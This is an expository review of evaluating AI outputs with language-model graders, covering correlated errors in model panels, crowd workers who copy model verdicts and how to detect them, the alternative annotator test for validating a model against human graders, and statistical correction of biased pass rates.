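Law provides a test with an official standard. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam with 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour written case analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish texts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part.

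The researchers also had models grade the written answers, and these grades often differed from the official committee's. One exam and three candidates are too few to establish how often model graders go wrong in law. All three models are from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Karp and colleagues list several weaknesses of the models they tested, including invented material, incorrect citations of legal provisions and poor legal argument. A grader with access to the statutes can check a citation, but must know the profession's standards to judge whether an argument is good enough for someone who will decide real disputes. A reference answer helps less with judging arguments, because a candidate can argue a case soundly in a way that the reference doesn't include.

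They also argue that the law needs graders that are always correct, not just correct on average. Most evaluations don't need a standard that high, and the physicians who graded HealthBench wouldn't meet it either. But it is the relevant standard when a single grade decides whether a person may sit on the Chamber.

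## Can a pool of graders that includes models agree and still be wrong?

Suppose an evaluator uses nine language models to judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and all nine pass it. Their agreement is strong evidence if they make mistakes independently, because nine independent mistakes about one reply would be very unlikely. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so if one model wrongly passes a reply, the others may too. A crowd of people can have the same problem if some of them copy their answers from a model.

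### How many votes a panel is worth

An evaluator can measure how much two graders' mistakes overlap with the phi coefficient, φ. For each grader, the evaluator writes 1 for every item the grader gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, and φ is the correlation between the two lists. If two graders are each wrong on a third of the items and err independently, they will both be wrong on 11% of them. If φ is 0.391 instead, they will both be wrong on about 20%.

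Suppose that *k* graders have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same φ. The average of their errors then has variance σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)φ] / *k*. The average of *n* independent graders' errors would have variance σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ],

which is the panel's effective number of votes. For nine graders with an average φ of 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five such graders are already worth 1.95 votes, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.56.

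Effective votes measure how much the extra graders add, not how accurate the panel is. Nine nearly identical graders could each be right 95% of the time, but any one of them would do just as well alone.

### A panel of nine models

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies. Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which the grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three collections (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, which has a slightly different task) and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbot replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

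For each test, Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates as the real models but erred independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Nine independent graders (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
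| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell short of the simulation by 7 to 22 percentage points and never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Independent graders who agreed that often would have been right on nearly all of them. Unanimous verdicts were still better evidence than split ones, which were right 63.1% of the time.

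Using models from different companies helped very little. The average φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made matters slightly worse, raising the average φ to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

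Weighting the votes didn't help much either. Dawid-Skene weighting lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, at 89.5%, but closed only about a tenth of the gap to the simulated panel. Weighting each model by its known accuracy, which requires the correct answers, raised MNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. A method that also used the correlations between models closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. Weighting can't produce a correct answer that no grader gave, and on 51 MNLI items all nine models were wrong.

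The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to panels, because an evaluator needs correct answers to find out which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so picking one at random would, on average, have given accuracy 4.5 points below the panel's. An evaluator with no trusted labels therefore has some reason to use a panel, though three to five models would give most of the benefit.

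### Are the shared errors really errors?

Kohli's ground truth for the three inference tests is a vote among lay annotators, and he deliberately drew a third of the items from those they disagreed on most. Careful readers would disagree, for example, about whether "A woman is holding a baby" implies that she is holding her own child. If the models all take the reading that 45 of the 100 annotators chose, they all count as wrong.

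This explains some of the results. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third that annotators disagreed on most, and on 22 no answer was chosen by even half the annotators. On average, about 35% of the annotators chose the same wrong answer as the panel. But excluding those 22 items still leaves 29, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item among all 1,000.

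Other results also suggest that the correlation is real. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench doesn't depend on a vote among annotators, and it gave the lowest figure of the four. (It isn't a perfect check, since any item with a wrong label would make nine correct graders seem to err together.)

The size of the shortfall is less certain. Even a perfectly careful reader would differ from the majority on some contested items, so it isn't clear that any panel could reach 94% on MNLI. The 6.8-point gap on RewardBench is probably a better guide to how much shared mistakes lower a panel's accuracy than the 22-point gap on MNLI.

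The same problem affects a comparison with people. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But the majority of those same annotators defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. This favours people in the comparison, although they may well be more independent than models.

### Graders that share mistakes with the models they grade

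Shared mistakes also matter when only one model does the grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

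Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Here is how that distorts the scores. Suppose that the grader gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that it marks two other models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it really gets right | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that match the grader's | 55 | 75 |
| Wrong answers that match the grader's | 9 | 3 |
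| Score from the grader | 64 | 78 |

The weaker model gains credit for nine mistakes it shares with the grader and loses credit for five correct answers that the grader got wrong. The stronger model gains credit for three shared mistakes and loses credit for fifteen correct answers. The real gap of 30 points between them shrinks to 14, and a perfect model would score 80. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders likewise inflated the scores of less accurate models and understated those of more accurate ones. Giving the grader a reliable reference answer would avoid the problem.

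The inflation was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. This resembles self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own work, which Krumdick and colleagues suspected in the grader for FrontierFinance. But a grader can overrate models from its own company without recognising or preferring their work, because models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator could separate the two causes by checking where the extra points come from. If they come from questions that both models get wrong, the cause is probably shared error. If the grader also gives its own company's models higher marks for answers that are equally good by an independent standard, that is better evidence of preference.

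### False facts that every grader accepts

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often a panel unanimously accepts a false statement. Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a collection of factual claims with supporting evidence, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families then judged the claims from memory. For this part of the analysis, they included only false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected, to leave out errors that were too obscure.

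All three models accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about 3 times as many as if their mistakes had been independent. They accepted 3.1% of the claims with a false name, about 18 times as many as if their mistakes had been independent. False names were the less serious problem despite the larger ratio, which was high because independent mistakes would have coincided on only about one claim in 600. In a third set, with other details changed, the ratio was 55, but it came from a single claim. An evaluator therefore needs to know the rate of unanimous mistakes as well as the ratio.

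When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, the models never unanimously accepted a false number or name. This test was easy because each false claim differed from its reference in one detail. The result was similar on SciFact, a set of claims about scientific findings, where the references were published abstracts not written with the claims in mind. The models unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims when judging from memory. They accepted none unanimously when given the abstracts, although the errors that individual models still made were somewhat correlated.

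A panel of larger models, two with about 70 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 claims when judging from memory, twice as many as the small panel. When that panel checked every claim it had accepted against the abstract, a majority still accepted only two false claims.

References have limits too. If a search engine supplies them and often fails to find the right passage, graders reject true claims for lack of evidence. With a simple keyword search on SciFact, the small panel accepted only about 2% of false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from about 60% to 30%. References can also distract graders from faults that the references don't address. Zhou and Lin included 300 claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the small panel accepted four of these without references and 42 with them.

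Models that have all learned an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller would make the same kind of mistake. As with lay raters, a pharmacist who sees only the replies the graders disagree on wouldn't catch the error, but giving every grader the product information would probably reveal it.

### Shared mistakes about the standard

Graders can also share a mistaken idea of what a rubric means. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different type of grader would make different mistakes. They compared two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 human-graded items from seven benchmarks. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

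Seven of the nine sets of items used ordered scales, and on all seven the graders agreed more with one another than with the human grades. On HelpSteer2, which rates chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between graders and 0.31 between graders and human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on these sets. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model made the same mistake on similar items. Each company's more expensive model made the same errors almost as often, and combining several graders' verdicts never reliably beat the best single grader.

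These models were current in September 2026, so correlated errors aren't limited to the older models that Kohli tested. But some of the "errors" are open to dispute. The benchmark had grades from several people for 72 of Jev's 84 most confident errors, and those people disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72.

The human raters may also have followed conventions that the models never saw, since the raters had the original instructions and the models read rewritten versions of the rubrics. In ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the human labels put 36% of the items in the top two of five levels. Jev and the three language models put at most about 4% there. A person with only the written rubric might have been just as strict. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by giving untrained readers the same rubric text, or by showing the models sample essays for each level.

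The Decider was much less strict on ELLIPSE, and in one version it matched the human labels about as well as the raters matched each other, so models don't have to share this strictness. Elsewhere, though, the language models also made most of the Decider's confident errors. This may be because the Decider was trained partly on synthetic examples labeled by a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. Training on another model's labels can pass on its mistakes, even when the two models have different developers and designs.

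### Panels that agree with experts

Panels of models have also agreed closely with experts. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro decide whether financial reports met specific criteria, and compared their verdicts with those of three financial analysts who each had about ten years of experience. The three models were unanimous, and so were the three analysts, on 2,867 of the 4,052 items. The two groups gave the same verdict on 98.7% of these. Across all items, the models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.4% of the time. A model and an analyst agreed slightly more often (84.8%) than two analysts did (81.1%).

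This is good evidence that the panel could replace the analysts for this task, but the 98.7% leaves out 569 items on which the models were unanimous and the analysts weren't. An evaluator who sees only the models' verdicts can't tell which items those are. Across all the items on which the models were unanimous, they could have matched the analysts' majority anywhere from 82% to 99% of the time, depending on how that majority went on the 569. The overall figures imply that the two majorities matched only about 70% of the time on the 1,185 items where at least one group was split.

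Luan and colleagues then used unanimity as a filter. Models wrote 14,450 criteria, and they kept only the 3,687 on which the three graders agreed about all ten reports on a topic. Dropping the criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed left 2,600. The team calls these "gold", but explains that the word means reproducible, not proven correct. The filter may also remove important criteria that often divide graders, such as whether the report's reasoning is convincing.

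They checked for self-preference by removing one grader at a time. Google's system kept its rank without Gemini as a grader, and ChatGPT fell one place from a near tie without GPT-5.4. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it is a weak test of the individual grades because the filter had already removed every criterion on which one grader disagreed with the other two.

Medicine has similar results. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models scored 300 diagnoses that panels of experts had also scored. A second group of human panels rescored 30 cases, and the models' scores were closer to the experts' than the second group's were. This suggests that the models could replace a second human opinion there. It doesn't mean that they understood the cases better, because 30 cases is a small sample and combining several models reduces random error.

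The measure of agreement can also make a panel look more accurate than it is. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, compares its panel's scores with those of 20 clinicians after rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. The resulting figure, like a correlation, would not show whether the panel scored every reply too generously.

### Why some panels do better than others

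The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, while Luan and colleagues compared models' agreement with analysts to the analysts' agreement with each other. A panel worth two independent votes can do no better than its best member and still agree with analysts as much as they agree with each other, because its members' errors can be highly correlated but rare.

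Where graders get their information also matters. Luan's graders had the report and an explicit criterion in front of them, whereas Zhou and Lin's had to recall the facts. The same three models did much better with references, so missing information must explain many of their shared mistakes. But models can share mistakes even when they have the text they need. The inference tests required no outside facts, yet the models all tended to mark contradictions where most annotators didn't, which accounted for about half of the 51 items that every model got wrong. The models also had the ELLIPSE essays in front of them, but may have lacked the raters' understanding of what each level meant.

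A panel can also look better than it is if the test contains few errors of the kind that models tend to miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on versions researchers had altered. The test used a single grader, but a panel whose members all missed the same alterations would do no better. Evaluators can check how reliable unanimous approval is by adding plausible errors to the test and counting how many every grader accepts.

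### Crowd workers who use models

Luan's analysts were a useful check because their judgements were presumably their own. Evaluators can be less sure of that with crowd workers, who can paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky and others estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of workers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and others, 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing, and the share may differ for multiple-choice grading, where copying saves less effort but is harder to detect.

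*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, most commonly to evaluate the outputs of AI models, and 44 of those 100 had noticed workers using language models. The survey didn't estimate how many workers do this. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed it (60%), which suggests that others had missed it. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

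The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak signs of model use. Nearly two thirds mentioned a writing style typical of AI, and the same share mentioned implausibly fast work. Only nine had workers who admitted using a model. Of the 44 researchers, 57% excluded the suspect answers, but 14% kept them and treated them like the rest. Many had warned workers not to use models or had disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating less convenient but not impossible.

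One problem with hidden copying is that it leaves a crowd with fewer independent graders than it appears to have. Suppose ten workers grade a reply and four of them submit the same model's verdict. If all ten are equally accurate and the other six err independently, the average correlation between two workers' errors (φ) is 6/45, or 0.133, across the 45 pairs. The ten workers are then worth only about 4.5 independent votes.

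Workers who copy their verdicts from a model also distort the comparison between people and models. Suppose a model grader matches the verdicts workers reach themselves 70% of the time. If 34% of the workers copied their verdicts from that same model, the measured agreement would be 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.70, or about 80%, and the evaluator would overestimate how closely the model's grading matches people's.

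### Detecting copied grades without the right answers

A pass or a fail has no writing style, so software that detects AI-written text can't help with grades. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that looks for information in a worker's answers that a model doesn't provide. For pass-or-fail grades, it works roughly as follows:

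1. The evaluator has a language model grade the same items.
2. She sorts the items into two groups, those the model passed and those it failed.
3. Within each group, she counts how often a worker agrees with another worker about the same item.
4. She subtracts how often the worker's verdict on one item matches the other worker's verdict on a different item from the same group.
5. She averages the results, giving more weight to the larger group.

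If honest workers pass 70% of the replies that the model passed, two honest workers' verdicts on different replies will match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If their verdicts on the same reply match 78% of the time, each scores 0.20, the difference between the two rates. A worker who copies the model passes all of these replies, so he matches an honest worker 70% of the time whether they grade the same reply or different ones, and scores 0. Two workers who both copy the model also score 0, because they always agree, even on different replies.

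The calculation works this neatly only if the evaluator's model gives the same answers as the one the workers use. When Zhang and colleagues used different models, or ran the same model twice, some correlation remained. With the same model, honest workers' answers still had more in common with one another than with the copied answers. That is enough to catch workers who copy some or all of their answers, but not someone who works out her own answers and then deliberately blends them with the model's.

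To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers then measured the probability that a randomly chosen real worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On a dataset in which people compared chatbot replies, this probability was 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best existing methods and 0.68 for Dawid-Skene. On three datasets about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the method beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02. Real cheaters may be harder to find than simulated ones, and some of the workers the researchers counted as honest may have used a model themselves.

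The method also works best on items where honest people differ from the model. When workers judge whether a reply is polite, for example, several careful workers will sometimes notice a patronising phrase that the model accepts. But when they check whether a stated dose matches the product information, nearly every honest worker will give the same answer as a competent model, and will therefore score close to zero, just like a worker who copied.

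## How can one test whether a model may replace human graders on a given task?

Suppose three physicians and a model have graded the same 100 chatbot replies for how they handle a possible emergency, and the evaluator wants the model to grade the next 10,000 alone. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It compares the model with each human grader, using the other humans' grades as the standard. A kappa of 0.6 between the model and the physicians wouldn't be enough to decide, because nobody has established how high kappa has to be.

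### The alternative annotator test

The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model grade the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person, say the first physician.
3. For each item, she checks whether the model or the first physician is closer to the remaining people. With labels such as pass and fail, closeness is the share of those people who chose the same label. With scores, it depends on the distance from their scores. A tie counts for both sides.
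4. She calculates ρ(model), the share of items on which the model was at least as close as the physician, and ρ(physician), the share on which the physician was at least as close as the model.
5. She chooses a margin ε that allows for the model's lower cost, and uses a paired t-test to check whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(physician) − ε.
6. She repeats steps 2 to 5 for each of the other people and corrects the results for multiple comparisons.
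7. She calculates the winning rate, which is the share of people the model beat. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose the model and the first physician tie on 70 of the 100 replies, the model is closer on 14, and the physician is closer on 16. Then ρ(model) is 0.84 and ρ(physician) is 0.86. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.2) / 0.055, or −3.3, and the p-value is below 0.001, so the model wins even though it did slightly worse than the physician. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.07 and the model doesn't win.

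The correction in step 6 is needed because three comparisons give the model three chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which suits comparisons that share data. With three people, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. She finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold and counts that comparison and all those before it as wins for the model.

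Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because it represents the money and effort that the model saves, and experts cost the most. But evaluators often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences, which is a reason to choose a smaller margin. An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can often determine whether the model passes. In a closer analysis of four models, almost every model passed on almost every task with margins above 0.3, and almost every model failed with margins below 0.05.

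### Which tasks the models passed

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten collections of human grades. They used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only four of the six could handle images. The prompts included no worked examples.

| Task | Human graders | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a restaurant review | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
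| Sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| How two words are related | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Describing an abstract shape | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| How an article frames climate change | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of a prompt | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of a skin lesion in a photograph | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
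| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of a summary (SummEval) | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

The models did worst against experts, even though they were allowed the largest margin there. But failing the test only means that the data didn't show the model to be good enough. MT-Bench had about two graders per item, so leaving one out usually left a single person as the standard, and that makes it hard for any model to win convincingly. Current models might also do better.

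An evaluator should test a model on each criterion separately, because results for a whole task can hide large differences between criteria. On the skin photographs, all the models passed on the criteria about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On the replies to teenagers, all of them did well on sensitivity, but there were four of the other nine criteria on which none passed.

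The test can also pass a poor grader when one label is much more common than the others. In SummEval, the experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 on 89% of the summaries, so a grader that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across SummEval correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that the rare bad summaries count as much as the many good ones.

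### Three lawyers and 50 exam answers

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used the test to justify having models grade answers to law exams. Their benchmark, LEXam, draws on 340 exams from the University of Zurich and includes 2,841 open questions with reference answers by the professors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each score a reply against the reference answer, and the lowest of the three scores counts.

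To check this panel, three lawyers with doctoral-level training scored 50 AI-written answers from 0 to 10, which took each of them about ten hours. The panel was closer than the first lawyer to the average of the other two on 36 of the 50 answers. It beat the second lawyer on 34 and the third on 37. All three wins were significant after correction, so the winning rate was 1.00. Fan and colleagues set the margin at zero, which is very strict, because a fourth lawyer just like the other three would be closer about half the time and would almost certainly fail.

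The absence of ties in the count weakens the result. The wins and losses add up to 50 for each lawyer, although the panel and a lawyer probably gave some answers the same score. If Fan and colleagues counted ties as wins for the panel, they overstated its lead. For example, if ten of its 36 wins over the first lawyer were ties, that lead would narrowly miss significance.

They also chose the panel after trying twelve graders or combinations of graders on the same 50 answers. Taking the lowest score makes sense because models tend to be lenient, but a panel chosen this way needs to be confirmed on new answers. Grading alone, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B beat none of the lawyers, and GPT-4o beat two. GPT-4o's result shows that a grader can pass despite a considerable bias, since its scores averaged 1.19 points above the lawyers'. This bias would matter if the evaluator wanted to know how many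 answers deserve at least 5.

### Why a grader in the middle wins

The lawyers often disagreed. Their average weighted kappa was 0.49, and two lawyers' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Such disagreement favours a grader whose scores lie in the middle.

Suppose that each lawyer's score is a central value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ², and that a model always gives the central value. The difference between the model's score and the average of two lawyers has a variance of σ²/2. For the third lawyer, the variance is σ² + σ²/2, because her own error comes on top. The model is then closer on a share of answers equal to

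1/2 + arcsin(1/√3) / π,

which is about 70%. The panel's actual figures were 72%, 68% and 74%.

So the panel did about as well as a grader that always gives the score lawyers would give on average. This is useful because getting that average from people would require many lawyers per answer, but it isn't necessarily the score an answer deserves. The test also becomes easier to pass as people disagree more. A model whose errors are as large as a lawyer's wins half the time, so it can make larger errors and still pass if the lawyers do too. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by recruiting weak graders for the model to beat. They ask evaluators to publish how much the people agreed and, if agreement is low, to use a margin below 0.1 and more items.

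The simplest way to stay in the middle is to give every answer the same score. Fan and colleagues found that a grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 won 50.7% of the comparisons with the lawyers. It failed the test even with a margin of 0.15, but partly because there were only 50 answers. With 200 answers, the 0.2 margin for experts and the same share of wins against each lawyer, the p-values would be about 0.001, and this grader would pass without reading the answers. An evaluator who uses a generous margin should therefore check whether a constant score also passes.

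### Errors that all the people share

Suppose a reply gives an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller, and the model correctly fails it. If all three human graders remember the outdated figure and pass the reply, each of them matches the other two and the model matches nobody, so the model loses all three comparisons. If one grader knows the right figure and fails the reply, the model ties with all three. A model that made the majority's mistake would do better in that case, tying with the two graders who are wrong and beating the one who is right.

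Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this. The best possible grader under their test gives the majority's label when the task uses labels, and the average when it uses scores. On every item, such a grader is at least as close to the rest of the group as any left-out person is. The test therefore measures how well a model represents a group of people, so the group has to be worth representing. In LEXam, the lawyers and the models relied on the same reference answers. If a professor's answer is wrong, or the law has changed since the exam, all of them may make the same mistake. Rating indeterminacy is a problem for the test too, since a sound model can look wrong when people had to choose one of two reasonable grades.

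Where the right answer is available, the evaluator can use it instead of the remaining people's grades. For the dose, she would compare the model with each person to see which is closer to the product information, with a margin of zero. Calderon and colleagues describe this version and a similar one for an evaluator with only one trusted expert. She recruits some lay raters and tests whether they or the model come closer to the expert's grades. An evaluator who can afford one emergency doctor for 100 replies could use this test to decide whether lay raters or the model should grade the rest.

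### Correlation first, then agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests model graders in two steps. Fifty-four models and three people per item compared 1,994 AI-written answers with reference answers, and the people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first step, a model's scores must correlate with the average of the people's scores at 0.80 or higher. The second step uses Cohen's kappa to compare the model's average agreement with each person to the people's average agreement with one another, which was 0.801.

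Han and colleagues added the second step because correlation does not measure how harshly a grader scores. The first step is still useful because it would exclude a grader that gives every answer the same score. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step, and 27 of those passed the second.

The second step uses a z-score, which is the model's kappa minus the average human kappa, divided by the standard deviation of the human kappas. Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1 (23 models) and "super-consistent" if it is above 1 (four models). "Super-consistent" is too strong a term, because the highest kappa among the four was 0.813, barely above the human kappa of 0.801. If people's errors are independent, a grader that was always right could reach roughly √0.801, or 0.89.

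The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and it measures how much agreement differs between those pairs, not how uncertain the model's kappa is. If the three pairs agreed equally well, even a good model could fall outside the range. Allowing z-scores down to −1.96 would raise the number of passes from 27 to 33. The published z-scores also don't fit the human average of 0.801, since one model has a kappa of 0.798, which is below that average, but a z-score of +0.61. Han and colleagues explain that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula for it uses only the human graders.

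The alternative annotator test has the advantage of a proper significance test, while the two-step method is better at excluding graders that can't tell good answers from bad ones. An evaluator can easily run both on the same grades. Neither method detects errors that the human graders share. The high pass rate in *Judge's Verdict* applies only to a fairly easy task, in which the grader has a reference answer and the human graders agree well with each other.

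### When to repeat a validation

A pass applies to the items, prompt, model version and kind of output in the test. The results above show how much each of these can matter:

- **Items.** The models that could judge the colour of a skin lesion struggled with its shape. LEXam's 50 answers included only 13 in English, fewer than the 30 that Calderon and colleagues consider the minimum for their t-test, so the panel's pass says little about English answers on their own.
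- **Prompt.** When Calderon and colleagues added four graded examples to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on SummEval rose from 0 to 0.77. On the replies to teenagers, the same change lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03.
- **Model version.** Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six people on the skin photographs, and GPT-4o beat none of them. A developer can also change a model without changing its name.
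- **Kind of output.** Fan and colleagues report that model graders' scores matched experts' less well on answers written by people. They had designed the prompt for AI-written answers, which tend to be longer than those of students working against the clock. Their validation therefore doesn't justify using the panel to mark students.

The work needed to repeat the test depends on what has changed. If only the grading model or its prompt is new, the evaluator can have the model grade the old items and compare its grades with the human grades she already has. This takes little time, so she can do it after every update. But if she keeps adjusting the prompt until it passes on the same items, she will partly be selecting a prompt that passes by luck, so she should hold back some graded items for a final check.

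If the criterion or the grading scale changes, people have to grade the items again. They also have to grade new outputs if the model will be used on a different kind of output, such as replies in another language or from a much better chatbot. The last case is easy to overlook because the grading model hasn't changed, but better replies may be harder to grade.

To use a model as a grader in several fields, the evaluator should test it in each field separately but correct for multiple comparisons across all fields. With five fields and three human graders in each, the evaluator would adjust all 15 p-values together and report how many fields the model passed in. A model that fails in one field may still be useful there if the evaluator uses a few expert grades to correct its average scores.

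### What to report

Calderon and colleagues ask evaluators who use their test to describe the human graders and their training, explain the margin, and publish both the winning rate and the agreement among the human graders. Evaluators should also report the average ρ(model) for every model they compared. This average is more informative than the winning rate, which with three human graders can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

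*LLJ Cards*, a proposal by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (September 2026), goes further. It lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, on five cards that cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the grader. Several of the answers would help a reader decide whether a validation still applies: the model's version and date of access, the parts of the prompt, how the evaluator computed the final score, and whether the test set included hard cases. Others would reveal choices that make a successful validation less convincing, such as which models and prompts the evaluator tried, when she stopped adjusting them, and whether she changed the criteria afterwards.

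The cards set no pass mark, so an evaluator could answer all 45 questions honestly about a grader that nobody should use. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with a chosen reference is only one aspect of validity, and ask what harm could follow from wrong results. On the emergency item, a patient with an overdose may stay at home. A hospital might therefore require the model to beat every physician instead of half of them, with no margin for cost. The cards also include a question about how the evaluator plans to maintain or retire the grader. For example, she could decide in advance to stop using it if a physician who checks 50 new replies each month finds more than a set number of missed emergencies.

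## How can a few expert grades correct many cheap ones?

A model grader that isn't good enough to replace experts can still save them work. If experts grade a random sample of the replies the model graded, the evaluator can estimate how far off the model's average grade is and correct it. This works for averages, such as a chatbot's pass rate, but it doesn't show which individual grades are wrong.

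### Correcting a biased pass rate

Suppose 55% of a chatbot's replies are good, and a model grader passes 95% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones. Good replies that pass make up 52% of all replies (0.55 × 0.95), and bad replies that pass make up another 18% (0.45 × 0.40). The measured pass rate is about 70%, which is 15 points too high.

If *s* is the share of good replies that pass, *f* the share of bad replies that pass, and θ the true pass rate, the measured rate is

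*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, it is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 55%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model graders.

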